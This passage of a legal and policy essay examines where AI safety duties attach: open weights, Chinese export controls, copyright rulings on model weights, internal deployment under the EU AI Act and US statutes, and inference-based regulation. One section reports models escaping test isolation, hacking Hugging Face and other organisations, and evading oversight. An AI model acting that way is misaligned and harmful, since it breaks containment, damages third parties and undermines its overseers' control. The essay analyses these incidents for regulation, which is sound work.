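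The main disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it may help attackers more, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence would take years. The answer probably differs by field. A company can patch its software within days of learning about a flaw, and the model that finds the flaw can help write the patch, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly. So the strongest evidence for open weights, which comes from cybersecurity, is of little use in judging whether it is safe to publish a model that is good at virology.

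Amodei also does not say what should happen to a model that fails its tests. If the developer may not publish the weights, the test is a conditional ban on release, and the details of the condition matter a great deal. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source project Drupal, suggests letting a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

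Buytaert's second condition is sound for a model like Kimi K3, which Americans could have downloaded elsewhere, but it is riskier as a general rule. If several companies were about to publish equally dangerous models, each could say that blocking its own release would change little, and all of them would go ahead. A regulator would have to consider the releases together.

Much of the concern in Washington had little to do with catastrophe. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared these models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great public expense. The report also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do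 not detect. A rule about what American businesses may install could address dependence and hidden flaws, but it would attach to use and leave the published file available to anyone planning an attack.

By mid-October the government had neither imposed a general ban nor put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

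### China's position

China was the country best placed to stop the publication of Kimi K3, and it chose not to. Cheung and Wang attribute this to China's shortage of chips. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. With the weights, Chinese ministries and banks can also run models offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off.

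Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Beijing may feel it has time. Chinese experts told him that if a new kind of danger appears, it will probably appear first in American models, which are generally thought to be about six months ahead. Officials could then stop the next Chinese release. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to deploy the largest models at a threatening scale. This is somewhat reassuring about a lone amateur, but less so about a criminal group that can rent servers.

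Chinese scholars have proposed where to set the limit. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers of basic models should only have to file with the authorities. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally keep models that bear on national security closed. Huang Li would ban publishing any weights that someone could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. This is one of the few proposals in any country that tie a publication ban directly to a catastrophic capability.

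On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access to a model through a website, app or programming interface. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Most AI technology would stay free to export, and open-source exports would get simplified licences (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

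The draft is the clearest example so far of a rule that attaches to the weights. Whether a foreigner may use a Chinese model would depend on whether the file leaves Chinese possession. Like the American AI Diffusion rule, the draft would exempt technology that is already public, but its mention of licences for open-source exports suggests that, unlike under the American rule, a first release could itself need permission. If the final text keeps this, the Chinese government could examine a restricted model just before release, the last point at which anyone can stop its spread.

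Beijing has been reassuring about how it would use the power. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, but is not doing so.

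### What the file contains, according to two courts

A government that regulates weights has to say what they are. American export law treated them as technology. They can also be a trade secret while the developer keeps them private. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich considered whether they are copies of the works the model was trained on.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about training but still argued that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy into Britain by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available there. British law forbids importing an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. A&O Shearman's *Training And Deploying AI Models Around The World* (2025), written before the judgment, described the two difficulties: whether an intangible thing can be an article, and whether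 a model is an infringing copy merely because making it in Britain would have broken British law.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an intangible thing can be an "article", but that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs, so Getty lost on this issue. The judge later gave it permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

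GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had more success against OpenAI. It showed that ChatGPT would produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics must be fixed in the model's parameters, since they came out recognisably, and that this was a reproduction even though the parameters express only probabilities. The EU's exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI, because it covers copying for analysis, not storing whole works in a model. The judgment was open to appeal.

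The two results conflict less than they seem to. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its pictures, whereas GEMA could point to lyrics in the model's output. The courts also applied different laws to different kinds of model. A set of weights may well contain copies of some works but not others.

Whether weights contain copies affects where a copyright duty applies. If the invented company's weights contain a German song, each place where the company stores them holds a copy of that song. German copyright law would then apply to a copy on a server in Frankfurt, even though the training happened in Texas and Norway. On the London court's reasoning, bringing weights into Britain does not have this effect if they contain no copies, however the developer trained them.

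A safety duty doesn't depend on whether anyone can find specific content, such as the recipe for a pathogen, in the weights. The danger lies in what a person can do with the file, perhaps after training it further. Where the weights are stored also matters much less for safety than for copyright. A songwriter who wins a copyright case in Munich benefits from an order to delete the copy in Germany, since each copy infringes separately. Deleting the Irish copy of a dangerous model protects nobody, even in Ireland, if an identical copy is running in Singapore. Ireland has good reason to require security at a server on its territory, but a safety law that covered only weights stored in Ireland would achieve little even if companies obeyed it.

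### A stranger with a copy

Suppose the invented company publishes its weights. A programmer in Brazil who has never dealt with the company downloads them and trains the model on two billion tokens of text about viruses. On the earlier estimate, this takes a thousand rented chips a little over eight hours. At two or three dollars per chip per hour, the training costs roughly $20,000.

None of the rules above gives the programmer a safety duty. The job uses far too little compute to meet the Californian, New York or EU thresholds, and the AI Diffusion rule, had it survived, would not have applied to published weights. The company's licence might forbid the use, but the company has no practical way to detect it. Some licences don't forbid it at all, such as the permissive MIT licence under which Zhipu released GLM-5.2, as Lawfare notes.

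Brazil could act because the programmer is on its territory. Like most countries, it has agreed under the Biological Weapons Convention to prohibit anyone from making such weapons. But that prohibition concerns the weapon and may apply only once the project is well advanced. Brazil could also require anyone who modifies a powerful model to test the result. Careful businesses would comply, but the police would have no way of knowing about anyone who didn't.

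Buytaert would spread duties among everyone who still controls something: developers would be responsible for testing and release, websites that host models for recording where a file came from, and product builders for what a model may do. Including hosts is useful because they are few and easy to find, and they can slow the spread of a model by taking it down once somebody shows that it is dangerous. But one family of models has more than 100,000 derivatives, too many for any host to examine closely. Blocking files that match a known dangerous one would miss modified versions, because further training changes the weights. The programmer also doesn't have to upload the modified version.

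Only the company could reliably have prevented this, and only before publishing the weights. Its tests should therefore cover what a hostile stranger could make from the weights for $20,000. If the tests go badly, the company has options besides keeping the weights private. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for a stranger to reverse than training the model to refuse. Amodei also mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in separate modules as a possible way to make open weights safer.

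All this assumes that the law can reach whoever publishes the weights. The AI Act covers Moonshot if Europeans can download a Moonshot model with systemic risk, but European officials would have difficulty stopping a release by a company whose staff and servers are in China. They could ask hosts in Europe to remove the file, but by then it would be on thousands of disks. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks China might take part because a pandemic would threaten it too.

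## Release to the market and use inside the developer

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 for free, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights. Either way, the AI Act's duties attach when the developer first makes the model available in Europe. This rule is hardest to apply to models that a developer uses internally before then or never offers to anyone else.

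### Why product law starts at the market

The AI Act starts from European product-safety law. A manufacturer of toys or lifts can build whatever it likes in its own workshop, but must make sure a product is safe before first supplying it in the Union. This works well for ordinary goods because an inspector can buy the product in a shop or stop it at the border. German and Korean manufacturers face the same duty at the same point, so neither gains by moving its factory. The manufacturer can also still change the design, because no customer has the product yet.

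Product law doesn't need to cover what happens inside a manufacturer before a product is sold, partly because other laws do. Employers owe duties to their workers, and a separate EU directive on major accidents applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, whether or not they have sold anything. The EU has no comparable law for AI laboratories.

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that laws on frontier AI inherited three assumptions from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that the risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties should therefore start at market entry. These assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary product such as a toaster, but developers often use a frontier model internally before they release it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI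 had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

The internal version of a model can also be more dangerous than the released one. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change some of it and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

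### What counts as market entry in the AI Act

A provider can place a model on the market without charging for it, as long as it supplies the model as part of a commercial activity. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by Freshfields, include offering it through a programming interface, a cloud service, an app store or a chatbot on a website.

The Act treats "putting into service" as a separate event and defines it only for AI systems. A system, such as ChatGPT, is a model together with the software that lets it do something. A provider puts a system into service by supplying it for first use in the Union, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use.

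Under Recital 97 of the Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and then markets the system or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore cannot claim that the model was never placed on the market.

Market entry triggers duties that cover much more than the sale. Under the code of practice, providers assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before market entry. They agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to re-evaluate it after changes such as giving it new tools. But as with notification during training, the duties before market entry may not apply to a company that plans not to release its model.

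The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The unit in charge has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission is adding 38 to the AI Office.

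Market entry is a good stage at which to attach duties concerning misuse of a hosted model. Strangers gain access at that point, the developer can still refuse their requests, and regulators can see the launch. A company can avoid the duty only by giving up European customers. The law firm Weil advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts, but few large developers would want to do that. The user in Brazil benefits only indirectly, if the company finds it simpler to keep the same safeguards everywhere.

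### Whether use inside the company counts

Weil says the Act generally does not apply if a company never sells a model and only lets its own staff use it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume this. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the most detailed argument that the Act can apply. He finds four possible grounds in Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope.

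The phrase "own use" is the most natural basis for covering internal use. A developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent has supplied a system for its own use in the Union, and so has put it into service. The definition of an AI system does not require users to be outside the developer.

Pistillo's second reading extends "placing on the market" to cover a company that supplies itself. He cites a 2023 EU regulation that counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But he concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

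On the third reading, the developer is a deployer because it uses its own system, and the Act covers deployers located in the Union. The fourth reading relies on the rule about output used in the Union, which could apply if staff in Europe worked with research results from a system in California.

All four routes need some link to Europe. The invented company's managers and researchers are in California, and storing a copy of the weights in Ireland is probably not use. The first and third readings would apply if the company gave one engineer in Dublin access to the model, and would stop applying if it withdrew that access. So even if Pistillo is right, whether the Act covers a model that could escape from a Californian office may depend on where a few employees work.

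#### Models and systems

The Act's duties on systemic risk fall on providers of models. If the Act covered the company's internal system but not the model inside it, the company would owe almost none of the duties relevant to catastrophic risk.

The text gives some support for this split. Article 2(1) mentions putting systems into service, but it mentions models only where a provider places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market. Under Recital 97, the duties on models should apply once the provider has placed the model on the market.

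Pistillo replies that the models developers use internally are usually general-purpose. Pistillo argues that a developer has to build such a model into a system because it needs tools, permissions and access to computers to do useful work. Under recital 97, the argument continues, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market.

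The first two steps are convincing, since a model without tools can't run an experiment or edit a code base. The third is doubtful because the same recital seems to contain an exception to the rule Pistillo relies on. It says that the duties on models should "in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence only in a footnote.

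The exception is narrower than it looks, because both conditions have to hold. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot may well be essential to providing a service, and one that ranks job applicants affects their rights. An experimental model that a few researchers are testing probably meets both conditions. If it then broke into a stranger's server and read personal data, it would affect people's rights and the company could lose the exception, but safety duties that began then would come too late to prevent the break-in.

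Pistillo also argues that it would be perverse for the Act to cover internal systems but leave out general-purpose models, because it would then regulate the weaker models that companies use in-house and exempt the most capable. He is right, and the argument has some legal weight because European courts interpret laws in light of their purpose. But it is a better reason to amend the Act than to believe it already covers these models.

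#### The research exceptions

Even if the Act covers internal use, two research exemptions may still exclude it. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

The first exception depends on the meaning of "scientific". The preamble distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, the exception would cover a small model that researchers deliberately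 train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a large model that improves the company's next product.

This is a sensible place to draw the line for safety purposes, because a small, well-contained experiment endangers few people. Pistillo admits that courts may draw it elsewhere. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and the EU's data protection regulation counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A developer could also reasonably argue that nobody knows in advance whether a finding will end up in a product.

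Article 2(8) matters more for accidents during testing. Pistillo reads its exemption as covering only what happens before any deployment, internal or external, so it would end when staff begin to rely on the model. The exemption would still cover much of a model's early life, though he says it is unclear whether it covers all of the planning, pre-training and later training or only some of it. It is also hard to say when testing ends if a developer gives a half-finished model real work to see how well it does.

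### American laws that mention internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid most of these puzzles by mentioning internal use, and they impose the same duties on it. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its own models internally, and the developer must send the state a confidential summary, normally every quarter. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally".

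Both laws require the public transparency report only when a company deploys a model. A company that kept its best model in-house would therefore have to tell officials about the risks of using it but would not have to publish a report on it.

Neither statute defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could instead limit the total compute a company uses to run a model. Suppose the invented company's 500 engineers each have agents that process 20 million tokens a day. If the model has a trillion parameters and performs about two operations per parameter for each token, this comes to 2 × 10^22 operations a day. If the law defined extensive internal use as 1% of the training compute, the company would reach that amount after 60 days.

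A regulator could check such a figure against the data centre's records. But a model can do serious damage in a weekend, and Kwon and Casper accept that such a limit may not track risk. It would work better as a trigger for reports and audits than as the point when the company must start being careful.

California requires incidents to be reported within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among the staff who work on such risks and makes large developers provide an anonymous channel for concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's RAISE Act. This is a weakness because, for an internal model, the staff may be the only people who know anything is wrong.

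The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further in one respect. Developers of advanced systems would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, even for a model they had not released. But the main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as releasing the model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The ban would not affect a company that kept the model in its own custody. This is odd, because the bill directs the government to test for scheming and loss of control, which could do harm before any release.

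### Three gaps in January 2026

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its code with SB 53, the RAISE Act and AIREA as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps in how they deal with internal use.

One is uncertainty about scope, which includes the European dispute and the undefined word "extensively". They largely follow Pistillo on the AI Act, so their view that it covers most internal models has the same weakness as his reading of recital 97.

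Another problem is that the laws require assessments at particular times, while an internal model can change every day. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it, connects it to tools and gives it new tasks in February. By March it may have different abilities, though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The European code tries to deal with this by requiring an update when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material. California and New York also leave that decision to the developer, which sets its own criteria.

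The remaining gap is that regulators have less information about internal models. They can read about a public model in the newspapers, but they learn about an internal one mainly from the company. Under the European code, a provider's detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due when it places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, officials mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. The two American states receive summaries of the developer's assessments without the underlying data.

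Kwon and Casper add that officials may need information to establish that a law covers a company, but can't demand it until they have established that. This is a serious problem when the developer is new and secretive. It is less serious with well-known frontier developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, because officials know whom to ask, though they may not know that a particular model exists.

Regulators in other industries depend less on what companies choose to tell them. Kwon and Casper note that the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power stations, and that drug companies submit their trial plans before testing a medicine on people. A few resident inspectors at the largest AI laboratories would probably tell regulators more than longer quarterly summaries would.

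### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the intruder that Hugging Face's investigators had traced with the help of a Chinese open-weight model turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills internally, with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

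Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only, which was the main driver.

In July, OpenAI described the second model as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The term suggests a product on its way to customers, but by late August the company was calling the model "internal-only". The difference matters legally because, under the AI Act, a developer preparing a model for the European market owes duties during development, while one that never means to sell the model may owe none. OpenAI may not have had the Act in mind when it changed its description.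 But a duty that depends on the developer's intentions is hard to enforce when the developer can describe those intentions afterwards.

There have been other such failures. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports further cases at Britain's AI Security Institute. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe as California defines it, but they show that a model can harm third parties before its developer has released it. A rule based on market entry does not cover that harm.

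#### Which laws required a report

| Law | Status in July 2026 | Application to the incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties in force; fines possible from 2 August | Reportable, according to Bastians and Herbosch; other lawyers think testing is exempt |
| SB 53 | In force | Unclear |
| RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027 | None |
| AIREA | Bill | Its ban would not have applied without a release |
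| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Its reporting duty excludes structured testing |

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That could depend on which models are involved. If GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's incident, was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI owed lifecycle duties for at least that model. If the research model had acted alone, the Commission would first have had to establish that the duties cover internal use.

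OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident but has reported later ones less consistently. In September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report after OpenAI's agents took over a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although it was in contact with the office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

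In California, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. Most of the list requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody appears to have been hurt. The exception is a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, so it could not easily claim that the test was designed to make them deceive it. It could still dispute that the models used deception, or that the catastrophic risk was materially higher. The statute exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public might not learn whether a company had filed one.

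On 23 July, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as a reason for it. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report dangerous events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so the bill would have missed this incident. The draft predates the disclosure by three days, which may explain the gap.

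Ordinary criminal law does not fill the gap very well. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, observes that a person who did the same thing would have committed several crimes. But hacking offences generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI liable and agreed to work with it to repair the damage.

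#### What the authorities did

At first the Commission had to rely on cooperation. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed it by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. On 29 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Huxiu reports that there were more than thirty recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

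According to the certification company Nemko, the requests covered how developers protect their models against theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they follow up the evaluators' advice. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

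Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter as an investigation of both companies and says the case raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act. If they are right, the Commission can ask a provider about the security of the models it sells but may be unable to punish the provider for what an unreleased model did. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control.

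Requests for information are the mildest of the three powers that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes, and the Commission can escalate to the stronger ones. Even so, the requests covered matters that no regulator would otherwise have examined. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident in August, but Fortune notes that OpenAI had requested it and that it covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning signs that Axios describes had appeared weeks earlier. A regulator with legal powers can ask about dates that a company may leave out of a review it commissions.

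### Tests before release

Governments have mostly responded to dangerous models by asking for more tests before release. The United States has had a voluntary framework for such tests since June 2026, but it can't compel developers to take part and is poorly suited to research models that nobody plans to release. In Europe, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* says that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market.

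Such tests are necessary, but the July incidents happened during tests. Finding out whether a model can hack requires letting it try, often with reduced safeguards. If the AI Act requires the evaluation while Article 2(8) exempts how a developer conducts it, the law encourages a dangerous activity and leaves its safety to the developer.

A developer of a model above the compute threshold could owe two duties whenever it runs the model, whether for testing, research or work: to contain it and to report any escape within days. These duties would apply whether or not the company planned to sell the model, and whatever it called the activity, without bringing every experiment under the full Act. Small scientific models would stay exempt because they fall below the threshold. The added burden on large laboratories would be modest, since they already have strong reasons to contain their models.

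Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI's research model from its first run. Unless a regulator had inspectors on site or could examine the logs of the computers running the model, it would still depend on the company to disclose an escape that no victim had noticed.

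## The place where the model runs as the anchor

OpenAI's research model ran on computers in a data centre, and whoever operated them could have switched them off. Customers, employees and thieves all need chips to run a model. A law could therefore attach safety duties to inference, place them on the operator of the machines, and apply wherever the machines are. This is difficult because the machines answering one person's requests may be in several countries.

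### How a company serves a request

When the user in Brazil sends a request, it first reaches a server that checks the account and forwards it to a data centre with an available copy of the model. The company keeps copies in many data centres because no single one could handle all its customers and a nearby one answers faster. Each copy takes up two terabytes, so it has to be split across at least 25 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

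In the invented case, computers in Singapore process the request. If they are busy when the user sends a follow-up question ten seconds later, the company's software may automatically route it to Australia. The user will not notice, and the company's staff may not have decided where to send it.

Some providers let customers limit the choice of location. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, which is mostly about governing inference, reviews the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026. Amazon's cloud service could spread requests over several regions. Anthropic offered a setting with two values, "us" and "global". OpenAI let eligible customers fix a region for new projects, at extra cost for its newer models. These settings govern where a service admits and routes a request. They do not certify which chip processed it, so the customer has to trust the provider on that point.

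The host is often a different company from the developer. Google and Amazon both run Anthropic's models on their clouds. Google screens images customers send to those models for child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters. For some of the most capable models, Google also logs requests and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's practice. Two companies can therefore control the same request, so a law imposing a duty on "the operator" would have to specify which one it means.

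Some networks split one request among machines with different owners in different countries, so inference happens in several places at once. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may run it on a home computer, with no company involved.

A legislature could handle a request split across states by covering any inference that happens partly on its territory, much as New York covers models operating there "in whole or in part". Several states' laws would then apply to one answer. That is tolerable if each state requires only records and a named contact, but much less so if one state requires the operator to keep a request that another requires it to delete.

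### The case for starting from the hardware

A data centre, like a training site, is in one state's territory, so that state's officials can inspect it without another government's help. Its operator can tell them how many chips each customer uses, and can cut a customer off. This anchor also covers internal use, whether or not the model has reached the market, because a developer's own staff run inference too.

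Countries that train no frontier models have a further reason to attach duties to the place where the model runs. Ansari, drawing on work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, notes that few countries have the computing power to govern training, so the rest can mostly influence only deployment. Singapore cannot supervise the training in Texas, but it can set conditions for servers in its territory. The argument is weaker for Japan, which in the invented case has neither the servers nor the user.

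Proposals to use compute providers in this way come from work on training. As Ansari reports, Egan and Heim want the US government to make cloud companies check who is buying computing power for advanced AI, as banks must check their customers under "know your customer" rules. Heim and colleagues would have providers secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules. Ansari thinks the idea carries over to inference but would work differently. A customer who trains a large model is easy to identify and stays for months, whereas inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

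A harder problem is that the cloud provider's customer is often not the user. If the invented company rents its servers in Singapore, a customer check there will show that the customer is a well-known company in California. That company knows the account in Brazil, or perhaps knows only another business that built an app on the model and serves the user. Each business in the chain could check its own customers, but the cloud provider would add very little to that process.

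Customer checks are much more useful when the person renting the chips also runs the model. A thief with a copy of the weights would have to show identification before renting machines to run them. So would the programmer in Brazil who retrained a published model on a thousand rented chips. An escaped model would have to pass as a person or a company to rent chips. None of these checks is foolproof, but each creates a record where there might otherwise be none.

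American export law already contains one duty of this kind. A rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires the recipient, as a condition of the licence, to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### What operators can already do

Ansari's taxonomy covers how much a regulator could ask of operators today. It lists twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring inference, seven for verifying the results of that monitoring, and seven for enforcing limits. Ansari rates how close each one is to use.

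| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the commercial technology it would build on | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request; identifying accounts; filtering answers; suspending customers |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2 | Confirmation from a sealed part of the hardware of which model ran |
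| Requires R&D | Important components are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Only an academic concept | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses, for regulatory purposes |

The fifteen mechanisms are less impressive than they sound, because "deployable" means only that a provider sells something a regulator could build on, even if the result might not satisfy the regulator. Reporting test results counts as deployable, for example, although the reports' accuracy depends on the company's honesty. Companies also implement the same mechanism differently. Anthropic filters answers on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a free filter that the business using the model has to call separately. A law that only required "filtering" would bind the developer in the first case and perhaps its customer in the second.

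The ratings are mainly one person's judgement, based on academic papers and the companies' own documentation. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more pessimistic view. A second rater repeated seven of the twenty ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The usual statistic for agreement between raters is 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it, but seven ratings are too few for either figure to mean much.

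Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would hold up against different adversaries. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a highly capable state-level operator, though three are partly effective and the other seventeen are inadequate.

The result for states follows almost by definition, because nearly every mechanism needs the operator to report honestly and leave the controls switched on, and nobody can make a state that runs its own data centres do so. The figures for operators with fewer resources are more useful to a legislator. Nine mechanisms are adequate against an operator with few resources, but only two are adequate against one with moderate resources, and providers do not yet offer one of those two with their model services.

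These figures probably understate what the law could achieve against a commercial hosting company. Ansari rates each mechanism separately, but a regulator can combine them, send inspectors and check the records against the electricity bill. A company that could fool the software might still be unwilling to risk a large fine and the loss of its chip supplier.

Ansari classes promises to keep inference within a region as deployable, since providers can already make them, but also notes that nobody can establish where a machine answered a request unless the hardware itself confirms its position. Until chips can do that reliably, any duty based on location, such as one that begins when inference happens in Singapore, depends on the operator's account of where it happened.

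### The American rule of November 2026

The most developed law on remote use of computing power is an American export control. It came into force on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies even though the government is collecting comments until 19 January.

The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. An American exporter might need a licence to send advanced chips to Shenzhen, but a company in Shenzhen could rent the same chips in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, says the rule aims to prevent such circumvention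 through data centres in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever in the world the data centre is.

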